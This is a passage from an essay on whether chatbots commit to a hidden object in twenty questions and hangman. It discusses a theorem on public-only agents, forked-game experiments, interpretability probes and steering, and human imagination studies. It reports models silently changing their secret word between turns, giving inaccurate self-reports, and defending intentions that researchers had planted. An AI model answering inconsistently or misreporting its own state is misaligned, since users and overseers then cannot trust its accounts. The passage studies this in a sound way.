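Another reply to Kripke appeals to a second disposition, people's tendency to correct themselves. A player who has chosen an elephant and says that it lays eggs would probably withdraw the answer if someone asked, "Are you sure?" That tendency gives us a reason, independent of our own view of what the player should have said, to count the first answer as a mistake.

A tester can easily look for this tendency in a chatbot by copying the conversation after the wrong answer and asking the chatbot to check what it has said. If its disposition really fits an elephant, it should withdraw the answer that the animal lays eggs and keep the answer that it has a trunk, regardless of which came first. Just removing the contradiction isn't enough, because a chatbot with no object could do that by withdrawing whichever answer it gave last. The chatbot's corrections of other wrong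 answers, such as a claim that the animal eats meat, should also fit an elephant.

This doesn't completely answer Kripke, because corrections are dispositions too and can be wrong. A chatbot that gives in whenever a user sounds doubtful would withdraw its correct answers as readily as its mistakes. And even a perfect record of self-correction only shows what the chatbot will end up saying. It may be good evidence that the chatbot follows a standard, but Kripke would still ask why it ought to follow that standard.

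We only need to know what the chatbot would have said to say that its answer was fixed, but to say that it answered wrongly or lied about its object, we also need to know which object its answers were supposed to describe. If the chatbot consults a stored word, we can identify the object directly from that word. A disposition alone may also be enough to identify the object, if one object fits the disposition much better than the others and the chatbot's corrections lead back to it.

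### What the objection achieves

The objection from dispositions defeats one argument against commitment, which is that the chatbot can't have settled on an otter because "otter" isn't written anywhere. Even without the word, the chatbot's answers to every possible question could fit an otter.

It is much weaker against the regeneration test. A chatbot that names different animals when its final reply is regenerated isn't disposed to name any one of them, so it has no firm dispositional commitment either.

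The objection also gives no reason to think that any particular model has the required disposition. GPT-4o changed items in Luo and colleagues' games, which is evidence that it lacks this disposition, since a chatbot that met the four conditions would have named the same item throughout.

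## Whether a chatbot without private memory can keep a secret fixed

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (January 2026), Baldelli and colleagues argue that better training alone wouldn't fix GPT-4o's changing items. They offer a proof that a chatbot whose only memory is the visible conversation can't both keep a secret and answer consistently about it. If the proof covers every such chatbot, none of them can have a dispositional commitment to an object that the conversation leaves open, and the objection from dispositions fails for all of them.

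### The theorem

The theorem is about tasks, such as Hangman, in which a player has to make up hidden information, remember it, and give public answers that fit it. The player is a public-only agent, which means that the probability of each reply depends only on the public conversation so far. A chatbot fits this description if the service discards its hidden reasoning after every reply. Its activations don't change this, because the network computes them from the same public text.

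According to the theorem, a public-only agent can't satisfy both secrecy and consistency. Secrecy means the conversation leaves more than one secret possible, and consistency means all the replies fit a single secret that never changes.

Suppose the chatbot has shown eight blanks and the user has guessed A, N and T, so that the board now has five blanks followed by ANT. The proof then runs like this:

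1. By secrecy, at least two words fit the conversation. Here "elephant" and "sergeant" both do.
2. The user asks, "Is the word 'elephant'?" A host whose word is "elephant" must say "yes", and a host whose word is "sergeant" must say "no".
3. A public-only agent has the same conversation to go on in both cases, so it says "yes" with the same probability, p, in both.
4. Consistency requires p to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which is impossible.

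If the two cases are equally likely, the agent answers wrongly half the time, whatever p is. A larger or better-trained network would do no better, because the argument doesn't depend on what the network can work out.

### A player whose word is always "elephant"

A hangman version of the chatbot that always answers as if its number were 7 would play every game as if the word were "elephant", and keep no note. It shows eight blanks, puts A, N and T in the right places, and says "yes" to "elephant" and "no" to "sergeant". After the player has guessed A, N and T, both words still fit the board, so the conversation has not given the secret away. Whatever the player guesses, and in whatever order, the chatbot's answers fit "elephant". It is a public-only agent, and it appears to meet both requirements.

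The proof breaks down at step 2, which brings in a host whose word is "sergeant". This chatbot never has that word, so there is no second case for it to get wrong. Step 1 established only that "sergeant" fits the letters on the board. To reach the contradiction, the proof needs a further premise, that the player could have arrived at this same conversation with either word as its secret. If h is the conversation and S is the player's secret, there must be two different words, s and s′, such that

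P(S = s | h) > 0 and P(S = s′ | h) > 0

Baldelli and colleagues don't mention a constant secret among the limitations of their work. They remark in an appendix that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always produce the same secret, but they do so to explain why the models' choices vary so little.

They could reply that their instructions require the host to choose a word, and that the elephant player hasn't chosen one, just as the other chatbot didn't choose 7. That seems fair, and the theorem holds if "choose" means that different words must be possible after the same opening. But it then rules out only a choice that varies from game to game and leaves no trace in the conversation. It doesn't rule out a policy whose answers all fit one secret, which is all the objection from dispositions requires.

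### How much room the exception leaves

A public-only agent can be perfectly consistent only if the opening of the conversation determines its word, given the agent's answer policy. This is because a branching test that starts just after a perfectly consistent agent claims to have a word must single out the same word every time. If h₀ is the opening and S is the word, then S = f(h₀) for some function f, and nothing the user asks later can change S.

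The opening includes the chatbot's own first reply, so the word can differ between games. A chatbot that samples its replies might show six blanks in some games and eight in others, and answer as if six meant "planet" and eight meant "elephant". The number of blanks then records the random choice in the visible conversation, and the chatbot can recover the word from it on later turns because its weights encode which word goes with which number.

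A random number can also serve as private memory, even if no secret word is stored. If the software drew a secret number from 1 to 10 at the start and supplied the same number to the network at every turn, the network could use it to pick from a list of ten words. The replies would then depend on something outside the conversation, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Ordinary sampling doesn't provide this memory, because it makes a new random draw for each token.

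### A fixed secret and a private one

The hangman player seems to need both of the properties that cryptographers have long distinguished in commitment schemes, where a sender commits to a value and reveals it later. The scheme is binding if the sender can't change the value in between, and hiding if the receiver can't discover it early.

The elephant player's word is firmly fixed but easy to discover. A user can open a second conversation, give another copy of the chatbot the same opening, ask it to reveal the word, and then win the first game with one guess. Using six or eight blanks doesn't hide the word any better, since the user can copy the blanks too. A system prompt that the user can't see would make this harder, but then the chatbot would have some text that isn't public.

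*Vibe Password Generation*, a report from the AI security company Irregular, gives an idea of how well this trick can work on real models. Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations at a temperature of 0.7. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character password came up 18 times. Common password checkers rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits, which would mean that an attacker trying combinations blindly needed around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses. An attacker who had first asked another copy of the model could have started with the most common password and been right on the first guess in 36% of those conversations.

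Private memory alone doesn't make the secret hard to guess. Baldelli and colleagues collected the words that their models revealed, and found that the most frequent was "python" for GPT-OSS 20B and "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B, while Qwen3 32B tended towards "elephant" and Qwen3 235B towards "apple". A private note keeps the word from changing, but if most copies of a model would have written "planet" in it, the user is still likely to guess the word.

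### The forked games

To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play hangman against a chatbot for four turns and then copied the conversation. In one copy, the program asked the chatbot to reveal its word. In others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate, with five candidates in all, including the revealed word. A chatbot passed if it had kept the word out of the conversation and said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four. This form of branching test goes further than the shutdown experiment of Marioriyad and colleagues because the chatbot doesn't write its secret in its replies.

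They also used a medical version, in which the chatbot privately picks an illness and answers yes-or-no questions about its symptoms. They tested four models with public weights, at a temperature of 0.3, and played 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory. These are the pass rates for the plain chatbots and for the same models with a private note that the software makes them rewrite after every reply:

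| Model | Hangman, plain | Hangman, private note | Diagnosis, plain | Diagnosis, private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

The plain chatbots' scores are better evidence about these four models than about Baldelli and colleagues' theorem, though the researchers take them as confirmation of it. The elephant player is a public-only agent and would pass every game of this test, so the theorem alone can't explain why the plain chatbots nearly always failed. They failed because none of the four has an answer policy like the elephant player's.

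The hangman scores are roughly what we should expect from a player that chooses late. If such a player treated the five candidates as equally likely and ruled out all other words, it would say "yes" to the revealed word with probability 1/5 and "no" to each of the others with probability 4/5. Its chance of passing would be 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or about 8%. This comparison is only rough because the low temperature and the other words that fit the board would change the figure.

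Having a favourite word didn't help the plain chatbots much either. GPT-OSS 120B's revealed words were the most concentrated of any model's, yet its plain form passed only 12% of its hangman games. A model can be very likely to name "planet" when asked for the word and still answer the other questions without regard to that word.

The models failed in different ways, which Baldelli and colleagues sort into four kinds:

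- **Leakage:** the chatbot gives its secret away in the conversation. Qwen3 32B often did this in the diagnosis task.
- **Over-confirmation:** it says "yes" to several candidates. This was common for GPT-OSS 120B in hangman.
- **All denial:** it says "no" to every candidate, including the one it reveals. GPT-OSS 20B usually did this, much like the greedy player with no choice.
- **State substitution:** it rejects the secret it reveals and accepts a different one.

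Qwen3 32B probably scored poorly on diagnosis even with a private note because it leaked the secret it was meant to keep. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for openness and helpfulness causes this leakage.

The timing of the fork made little difference. In repeats of the hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B with forks after two, four, six and eight turns, the plain chatbot passed 8% to 18% of games, and the version with a private note passed 96% to 98%.

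Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems that store material from the conversation and retrieve it when it seems relevant. These passed at most 14% of hangman games with any model, which is unsurprising because they can't retrieve a secret that the chatbot never stated. The paper's claim that such systems do no better than a plain chatbot is broadly right, although one of them, Mem0, reached 50% on the diagnosis task with GPT-OSS 120B, nearly twice the plain chatbot's score.

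A model's earlier hidden reasoning can also serve as private memory. When the software let the models reread all of it, they passed between 82% and 98% of hangman games. The reasoning took up about ten times as much text as a separate note, which usually stayed under 100 tokens. Letting the model decide when to update its note worked less well. Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of hangman games that way, compared with 92% when the software forced an update every turn.

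### What commercial chatbots said about their word

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried a short game of hangman on three commercial chatbots. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, said it was thinking of a word and showed five blanks. The user asked whether the word contained an A, and it said no. The user then asked it to be completely honest about whether the word was written down anywhere it could see. It replied that no word was stored, and that its remark about thinking of one "was role-play, not an actual stored state".

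This admission is weak evidence for the theory, although it fits it well. The user's message invited the chatbot to admit that it didn't "have" the word, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might have said so anyway. A chatbot can also describe its own workings without having inspected them.

Gemini 3 provided better evidence, because its interface displayed a summary of its hidden reasoning. In the first turn, the summary gave the word as "galaxy". When the user asked about the letter A, the new summary gave the word as "jungle", and Gemini answered that there was no A. It had chosen one word, lost it between turns, and chosen another that required the opposite answer. Huang and colleagues similarly concluded that none of their 17 models kept a hidden state across turns.

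Gemini then offered to restart the game and publish a hash of its word, a code that anyone can compute from the word but can't easily reverse. The user could use the hash to check at the end that the word hadn't changed. But the user could also discover the word early by hashing every word in a dictionary until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the word before hashing. Gemini would have to remember both the string and the word, so it would still need somewhere private to keep them.

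Some services now provide such a place. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting, available on some models, that feeds the hidden reasoning from all earlier turns into the next reply. A chatbot using that setting isn't a public-only agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Anthropic's *Release notes* explain that a conversation moved to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning that other Claude models wrote earlier, but a conversation moved from Fable 5.2 to another model loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. If the developer made that second switch during a game, a word Fable 5.2 had chosen in its reasoning would be lost.

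## Looking for a commitment inside the network

A chatbot without private memory can still use more than the words of the conversation. The network's activations could represent an otter even if nobody has written the word.

### Activations as a place to keep a choice

For every token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers revise in turn. In a step called attention, a layer can also use the activations from earlier tokens. Suppose the user tells the chatbot to think of an animal and it replies "Ready". When the user asks about fur ten questions later, the network can use its activations at "Ready" as well as the word itself. If those activations represented an otter, they could guide the answer, so we can't assume that a chatbot stores only the text.

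Activations are an unusual kind of store, though, because the text and the weights determine them, apart from rounding, so the network can always compute them again from the conversation. Attention also works only backwards, so the activations at a token depend on the text up to that token and on nothing after it. If hₜ stands for the activations at token t, and w₁ … wₜ for the text so far, then

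hₜ = F(w₁ … wₜ)

where the trained weights determine the function F.

The user's questions therefore can't change the activations at "Ready", and an animal represented there would stay the same throughout the game. But it would also be the same in every game with the same opening, because a random draw affects later activations only through the token it selects. If those activations represented an otter, the chatbot would play like the hangman player whose word is always "elephant", except that part of the network would represent the animal.

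A layer can use only what lower layers have produced, so if a representation of the otter first appears two-thirds of the way up the network at "Ready", only the top third of the layers can use it at later tokens. That might be enough to name the otter but not to work out what otters eat.

### What would show a commitment there

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot has settled on an otter by the time it says "Ready". If it has, the researcher should be able to identify the otter from the activations at that word, before the user asks anything. The same otter should guide the answers in every copy of the game, even when the questions differ. And if the researcher changes the otter to a duck in the activations without changing the conversation, the chatbot should say that the animal has feathers, deny that it has fur, and name a duck at the end.

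Researchers often read activations with a probe, a simple formula they fit to predict some fact from those numbers, such as which animal a text is about. A successful probe shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but the network may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations (called steering), for example by adding the pattern of numbers that goes with "duck", and see whether the output changes.

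### A rhyme chosen before the line

The clearest evidence that a network can settle on a word early and use it later comes from studying how one writes poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, using a more interpretable copy of it. The copy has 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or rhyme.

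Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. When they steered at one token at a time, only steering at the line break had an effect.

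So a word was present in the network before it was written, and both the middle and the end of the line depended on it. But a rhyme is easier to settle than a secret object. The first line leaves few words that both rhyme and make sense, whereas "think of an animal" leaves hundreds. Two candidates were active at the line break, so the model seems to have narrowed its options without yet choosing one. The plan also had to last for only one line, with no questions to answer in between.

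The result may not be typical of the model either. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their method had missed the planning. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the cases they present are successes.

### Holding a word in mind

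*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles asking a chatbot to think of an object. Anthropic's researchers told Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They had recorded a pattern of numbers for each word when the model was about to talk about it, and they measured how closely the model's activations matched that pattern as it wrote the sentence.

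On average, every model matched the pattern for the chosen word better than the patterns for other words, and the match was weaker when the model was told not to think about the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, the match faded by the final layer, so the word had essentially no effect on what the model wrote. The match came and went from token to token, with no obvious regularity, and varied considerably between examples.

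The experiment shows that a network can represent a word without writing it. But the instruction had named the word, so the model didn't have to choose one and could have recovered "aquariums" from the text at any time. The researchers also measured only whether the network represented the word, not whether the word would have guided answers to questions.

Another of their experiments shows that a later answer can depend on earlier activations even when the text stays the same. They showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident. Then they added the pattern for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence. Opus 4.1 became significantly more likely to claim it had meant to say "bread", sometimes with an invented reason. Adding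 the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect.

This is direct evidence against the idea that only the words matter, because the conversation was identical with and without the added pattern. It also shows that a chatbot's account of what it had in mind can be unreliable, since the model claimed an intention that the researchers had planted. Self-reports are also incomplete. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an added concept only about 20% of the time, even at the most effective layer and strength.

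### An item that the model picks for itself

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study Anthropic published in July 2026, comes closer to the case of a secret object. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the activations at a given layer would affect the chance of each token now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. Applied to one set of activations, the lens gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model say.

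The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked highly in the lens. When they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

This result is limited as evidence of commitment because the researchers took the reading immediately before the name, when even a player that had chosen nothing until then would be about to produce a name. Regenerating the final reply has the same limitation.

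A second test looked for a commitment earlier, in the model's activations during the user's message. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and started its reply with a claim to have found one. The most likely next word was "elephant", which was already near the top of the lens at a comma in the user's message. When the researchers instead added the pattern for "lightning" to the activations during the user's message, the model wrote "lightning" at the right point in its reply and not before. The same procedure worked in most trials. An unwritten item was therefore present before the model named it, and altering the activations altered the name. The test did not include a series of different questions about the elephant.

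The lens can also detect something like a silent choice from a category. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at several layers, although nobody had mentioned oranges. "Lemon" sometimes appeared as well, and nothing required the model to choose one.

To test whether one representation can guide answers to several questions, the researchers gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. They then made the same swap in each case, replacing the representation of France with that of China, and the answers changed to fit China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times when made at double strength. A chosen object would need this kind of influence on every branch of a game. But the word "France" was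 in each prompt, so the experiment shows how a network uses an object it has been given. Swaps worked worst for number words, which suggests that a secret number would be hard to find this way.

The researchers also tested objects that the text only implied. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, it answered 6. Such swaps succeeded in 70% of 50 prompts on Sonnet 4.5. The model did not choose the spider, though, because the clue allowed only one sensible answer.

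### When a preference stops changing

A network may also lean towards an answer even if no single part of it represents that answer. Zhang and colleagues measured such leanings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, as it filled in a five-line template. In one version, the model had to determine whether four numbers add up to an even total, with the sums on the first lines and the verdict on the last.

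At every token before the verdict, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to the acceptable wordings of each answer as its next words, and took the difference between the logarithms:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ means that "yes" is more likely than "no", and at a δ of 2, "yes" has about 88% of their combined probability. They count the model as committed from the first token at which δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2, provided δ never changes sign afterwards.

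By this measure, the model's preference became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, in replies of roughly 37 to 54 tokens. In the three versions about even totals, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, so some long leads raised the average. In a replication with more tightly controlled templates, the average lead was 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. The measure tracks the verdict the model will give, whether or not that verdict is correct. In eight cases, the model settled early on a wrong verdict.

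The preference switched between answers about four times per reply in the basic version before it settled. The researchers tried a simple rule that counted the model as committed once δ reached 2 and had favoured the same answer for three tokens. On the even-total problems, the answer identified by this rule matched the final one only about 52% of the time, barely above chance. A tester who finds a strong preference for "otter" after two questions should therefore be cautious, since only later readings can show whether it lasted. Rules that the researchers tuned on earlier examples did much better, with 90% to 100% accuracy in the stricter replication.

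This kind of commitment is also not a free choice. The numbers in the prompt determine whether the total is even, so the model's preference can become stable because it has computed the sum, whereas with "Think of an animal" there is nothing to compute.

### A network can represent several possibilities at once

A player that chooses late doesn't need to represent one animal. It needs to know which animals are still possible and how likely each one is. If b(x) is the probability of animal x before an answer a, the probability afterwards is

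b′(x) = b(x) P(a | x) / Σᵧ b(y) P(a | y)

In the earlier example with four animals, a "yes" to fur leaves the otter and the beaver at 1/2 each.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for probabilities of this kind in activations. The researchers wrote programs that move at random between a few hidden states and print the letters F, Q or V. The current state affects which letter comes next, so a reader who sees only the letters can predict them best by tracking how probable each state is. The researchers gave long strings of these letters to six models with public weights, then fitted probes to recover those probabilities from the activations.

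Across 40 such programs, the probes at the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the probabilities. The probes recovered almost nothing when the probabilities were shuffled so that they no longer matched the activations. The models also appear to use this information. Replacing it with an unrelated set of probabilities made their predictions much worse, while interventions that kept the right probabilities left them about as good as before.

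These findings would fit a chatbot that hasn't decided on its object, and they give a concrete form to the superposition of objects that Shanahan and colleagues describe. But they don't show that a chatbot represents its candidates this way during twenty questions. Balcells and colleagues fitted their main probes only after 15,000 letters, far more text than a game contains, and chose programs whose letters the models could predict well.

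The result does show how a probe could mislead. If the activations gave the otter a probability of 51% and the beaver 49%, a probe that outputs only the most likely animal would output "otter" every time. The network would seem to have chosen a secret object when it was almost evenly divided between two. A tester should therefore read the probabilities of all the candidates, and repeat the reading as the game goes on.

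However, networks sometimes resolve an ambiguity internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model received a blend of two country names in sentences such as one about where someone's sister would like to travel. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other, and switched sharply between the two as the proportions changed. A network told to "think of an animal" could similarly settle on one without writing it, but the instruction doesn't supply specific options to choose between, as the blended name does.

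### Signals that the network doesn't use

Work on rhymes shows that information can be readable inside a model even when the model doesn't rely on it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. Probing alone would have suggested that all the models planned their rhymes, but when Ma and Rui replaced activations to test whether the models relied on this information, only Gemma-3-27B did.

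Zhang and colleagues found something similar. A probe recovered δ accurately from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.95. But when they steered along the direction that best predicted δ, the strongest push moved it by an average of only 0.115, compared with an average lead of about 2.58 for the favoured answer. None of the generated verdicts changed. Steering the individual attention components from which δ was easiest to read had no more effect than steering random ones. These were small pushes at a single position, so the results don't rule out that the model uses the signal, but they provide little evidence that it does.

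A network may also use the same information for some tasks and not for others. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and asked it either to name a famous author in the passage's language or to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" was readable through the lens in both tasks. When the researchers used the lens to swap "Spanish" for "French", the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

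The same could happen in twenty questions. "Otter" might be readable inside the network when the chatbot says "Ready", and might determine what it names at the end, while its answers about fur and feathers don't depend on it. Such a chatbot wouldn't be committed to the otter throughout the game. The plain GPT-OSS 120B, which had favourite hangman words, may have been an example.

Failing to find an object doesn't prove it is absent either. The standard lens covers only words that are single tokens, and the part of the activations it identifies accounts for no more than a tenth of their variation. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. Probes can also work less well on prompts unlike those they were fitted on. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe on two versions of their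 task and tried it on a version with a reworded prompt, its correlation with δ fell to about 0.44. A probe for "otter" that works on articles about wildlife might similarly miss an otter in a guessing game.

A direct test for a secret object would combine these methods. The tester would read the probabilities of all the candidates at "Ready", replace the leading candidate with another at that word only, and then ask different questions in separate copies of the conversation. If the swap changed the final name but not the answers about fur, the otter would be only the chatbot's most likely final answer. If all the answers fitted the old animal without the swap and the new one with it, that would be strong evidence of a stored commitment. Anyone with access to a model's weights could run this test, including outside researchers using public models.

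## Whether people's answers are fixed in any stronger sense

Nobody can change the object a person has in mind from an otter to a duck and replay the game, so tests on people have to be less direct. These tests still matter because Shanahan and colleagues describe what the chatbot lacks by comparing it with people. They write that it will not select an object and commit to it "as a human would (or should)", but they cite no evidence about how people play.

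The rules of twenty questions require the answerer to choose an object first and keep it, but whether people actually do so is a question for psychology. The regeneration test doesn't depend on whether they do, since it assumes only that a player who had chosen an object would name it both times. But if people often make up their answers as they go, the chatbot lacks nothing in this respect that ordinary players have.

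### If brains are deterministic too

Suppose a person's brain state, together with everything that will ever reach their senses, determines everything they will ever say. If determinism were enough for commitment, people would already be committed to every answer they will ever give. A woman who will name a heron in a game of twenty questions ten years from now would be committed to the heron today, even if she has never heard of the game.

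If determinism were commitment, it would also be impossible to cheat. A player might choose an otter, notice that the questioner is getting close, and switch to a beaver. If his brain is deterministic, he was always going to name the beaver, so on this view he was committed to the beaver from the start and never switched. An honest player's brain would be just as deterministic, so the difference between them must be something other than determinism.

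An objector could accept all this and say that everyone is committed to everything they will do. That is consistent, but it makes the objection much less interesting. The cheat would be committed in the same sense as the chatbot, so calling the chatbot committed would no longer mean that it plays like the honest player.

None of this depends on whether brains are deterministic. Even if random events in the brain sometimes affected what people say, a player who had settled on an otter would still have settled on one.

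### What one chatbot study assumes about people

Huang and colleagues contrast their 17 models with human players, but they tested no people. They suggest that a tester could use the number game to expose a machine, because a person's "yes" probabilities should add up to 1. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model they tested, would seem human, since its total was 0.98.

The prediction for people holds only if they choose a number when told to and answer honestly. If a fifth of them said they were ready without choosing one, and then said "no" to whatever number came up, the total would be 0.8. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a person who answers may not have thought of a number. Someone would need to measure how often this happens before using the total to tell people from machines.

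### What people leave open when they imagine something

Research on imagination gives some idea of how much people settle in advance. Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023), in *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, report five studies with more than 1,800 participants. In one, they told people to imagine, as vividly as they could, a person walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. They then asked whether the image had included each of nine properties, including the ball's size and colour, the table's shape and the person's height.

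According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind’s Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78% of people said that at least two of the nine properties had not been part of their image. People had usually pictured the size of the ball and the shape of the table, but often not the person's height or hair colour. Ullman (2023) reports in *The Mind’s Lazy Eye* that about 80% had not imagined what the person was wearing.

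Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers let people answer "I don't know", "I don't remember" or "Other", only about 4% used those options. A weak imagination doesn't seem to explain it either, since people who described their images as very vivid also left out basic properties.

In the last study, the researchers asked people to describe each property in their own words, without offering the option of saying they hadn't pictured it. 99% described the person's clothes, sometimes down to the rips in the jeans and a red streak on a shoe. If these people had imagined the scene in the same way as those in the earlier studies, at least 79% of them described clothes they hadn't pictured until the researchers asked. Ullman thinks they filled in the details on request without noticing, although he accepts that the data don't rule out that people had pictured the full scene and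 reported it accurately.

The result resembles Shkolnikov's objection to asking a chatbot which item it has selected. Asking as if an answer already exists can lead people, as well as chatbots, to produce one. We should be similarly cautious about people's reports of their own choices, since in experiments on "choice blindness" many people defend a choice they didn't make.

Perhaps people do form complete images but overlook parts of them, as they do with real scenes. Ullman proposed to test this by showing people real pictures very briefly, and bet that the details they missed would not match those people leave out of imagined scenes. A later preprint, *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, reports that such a comparison, part of a set of experiments on 3,895 people, found no correlation between the details missed and those left out. The experiments also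 suggest that people build a scene in a regular order, starting with the main objects and their positions, then physical properties, then colour and texture.

All of this still relies on what people say about their own images. Jorge Morales, a psychologist and philosopher who was not involved in the 2023 study, suggested a more objective check. People's pupils respond to imagined light, so an experimenter could ask someone to imagine a lamp, then measure their pupils to tell whether it was on or off before asking about it.

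People can also imagine a scene that contradicts itself. Arslan and Kominsky (2025), in *Blind spots in the mind’s eye*, gave 15 people a story in which the sun shone from two opposite directions, and had them imagine it for at least a minute. Only two noticed the contradiction, even after the experimenters told them the story contained an error. With a more bluntly worded story about a couch and a window, seven of another 15 found the contradiction. These groups were small, and the stories supplied the contradictions. But the results make it doubtful that people always consult one complete inner scene that would keep all their answers consistent.

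### Thinking of a dog

In twenty questions, a player who thinks of a dog may not have thought about its colour. If asked whether it is brown, the player can truthfully say that some dogs are. But a player who feels obliged to answer yes or no may picture a brown dog at that moment and say "yes", and then has to remember that the dog is brown. If an earlier question had been about guide dogs, the same player might have pictured a golden retriever and said "no".

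So this player chose the animal first and its colour later. The answers about fur, legs and barking depend on that earlier choice, but the answer about colour may depend on which questions came before it. If someone could run a branching test on this player, it would show that the player had committed to a dog but not to a brown one.

Whether an imagined dog is wearing a collar might be a safer example of something people leave open than what colour it is. Discover's *Why your imagination may be leaving out crucial details* reports that a strong majority of people pictured the colour of the ball, so many may also picture the colour of a dog.

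It is less clear how often people leave open the object itself. In one scene from the 2023 study, a person in a supermarket put a piece of fruit in a bag, and the researchers asked about the kind of fruit, among other properties. Ullman says that a significant number of people left out each property, so some must have imagined a piece of fruit without settling which fruit it was. Someone told to "think of an object" might also think of something vague and say "Ready". But the supermarket scene didn't ask people to choose a fruit, so the result probably overstates how often this would happen in a game.

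A player can also choose an animal without picturing it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cognitive scientist explains how we see what isn't real* (2026), Ullman says he can understand a sentence about three leprechauns on a trampoline without picturing it. Similarly, silently saying the word "otter" settles the animal as definitely as writing it on a hidden note would, even if the player pictures nothing.

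### Wheeler's game without a word

People can also play twenty questions without choosing an object beforehand. Scientific American's *Do our questions create the world* retells a "surprise" version of the game that the physicist John Wheeler used to describe. One player leaves the room, believing that the others will agree on a word, but they agree not to choose one. "The word wasn't in the room when I came in," Wheeler said. The first person asked thinks of an object only after hearing the question, and answers for that object. Everyone else does the same, but each new object must also fit all the earlier answers.

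Each answer is true of an object someone has in mind, but the object may change from one answer to the next, and the questioner can't detect this from the answers. Gemini 3 similarly changed its hangman word between turns. The group's game is a human example of what Shanahan and colleagues say the chatbot does.

Wheeler told the story to illustrate quantum physics. In *Law Without Law* (1983), he argued that what we can say about a particle of light depends on which measurement we choose, and that no hidden mechanism determines the result for a single particle. A deterministic chatbot does have a mechanism that determines its answer, so it resembles the party game but not the physics.

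Wheeler also pointed out that nobody can make two incompatible measurements on the same particle and compare what happened with what might have happened. A tester can make that comparison with a chatbot by copying the conversation. A tester who questions a person is nearly in the physicist's position, because the first question changes the person who hears the next one.

Wheeler's game suggests some indirect tests. Huang and colleagues argue that a player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the latest question, whereas a player without one also has to check every earlier answer. If people who claimed to have chosen an object answered more and more slowly as a game went on, they might be choosing it later than they claimed. The experimenter would need to shuffle the questions so that the hard ones didn't all come at the end.

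Another test would be to give every player the same instruction, then ask half of them about fur first and the other half about water first. If all the players had chosen before the questions began, the otter should turn up about equally often in both groups. A clear difference would show that the questions affected the choice. Equal results would be weaker evidence, because a player who chose late but judged the probabilities perfectly would also name the otter equally often in both groups. People are unlikely to be able to do that in their heads.

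### Keeping something in mind

An early choice can guide later answers only if the player remembers it. People can remember some things that are no longer in front of them, an ability psychologists call working memory. Huang and colleagues describe two common tests of it. In a digit span task, people hear or see a series of numbers and repeat it. In an N-back task, items appear one at a time, and people say whether the current item matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. Huang and colleagues note that the N-back task is a poor test of a chatbot's memory, because all the earlier items remain in its context, where it can look back at them.

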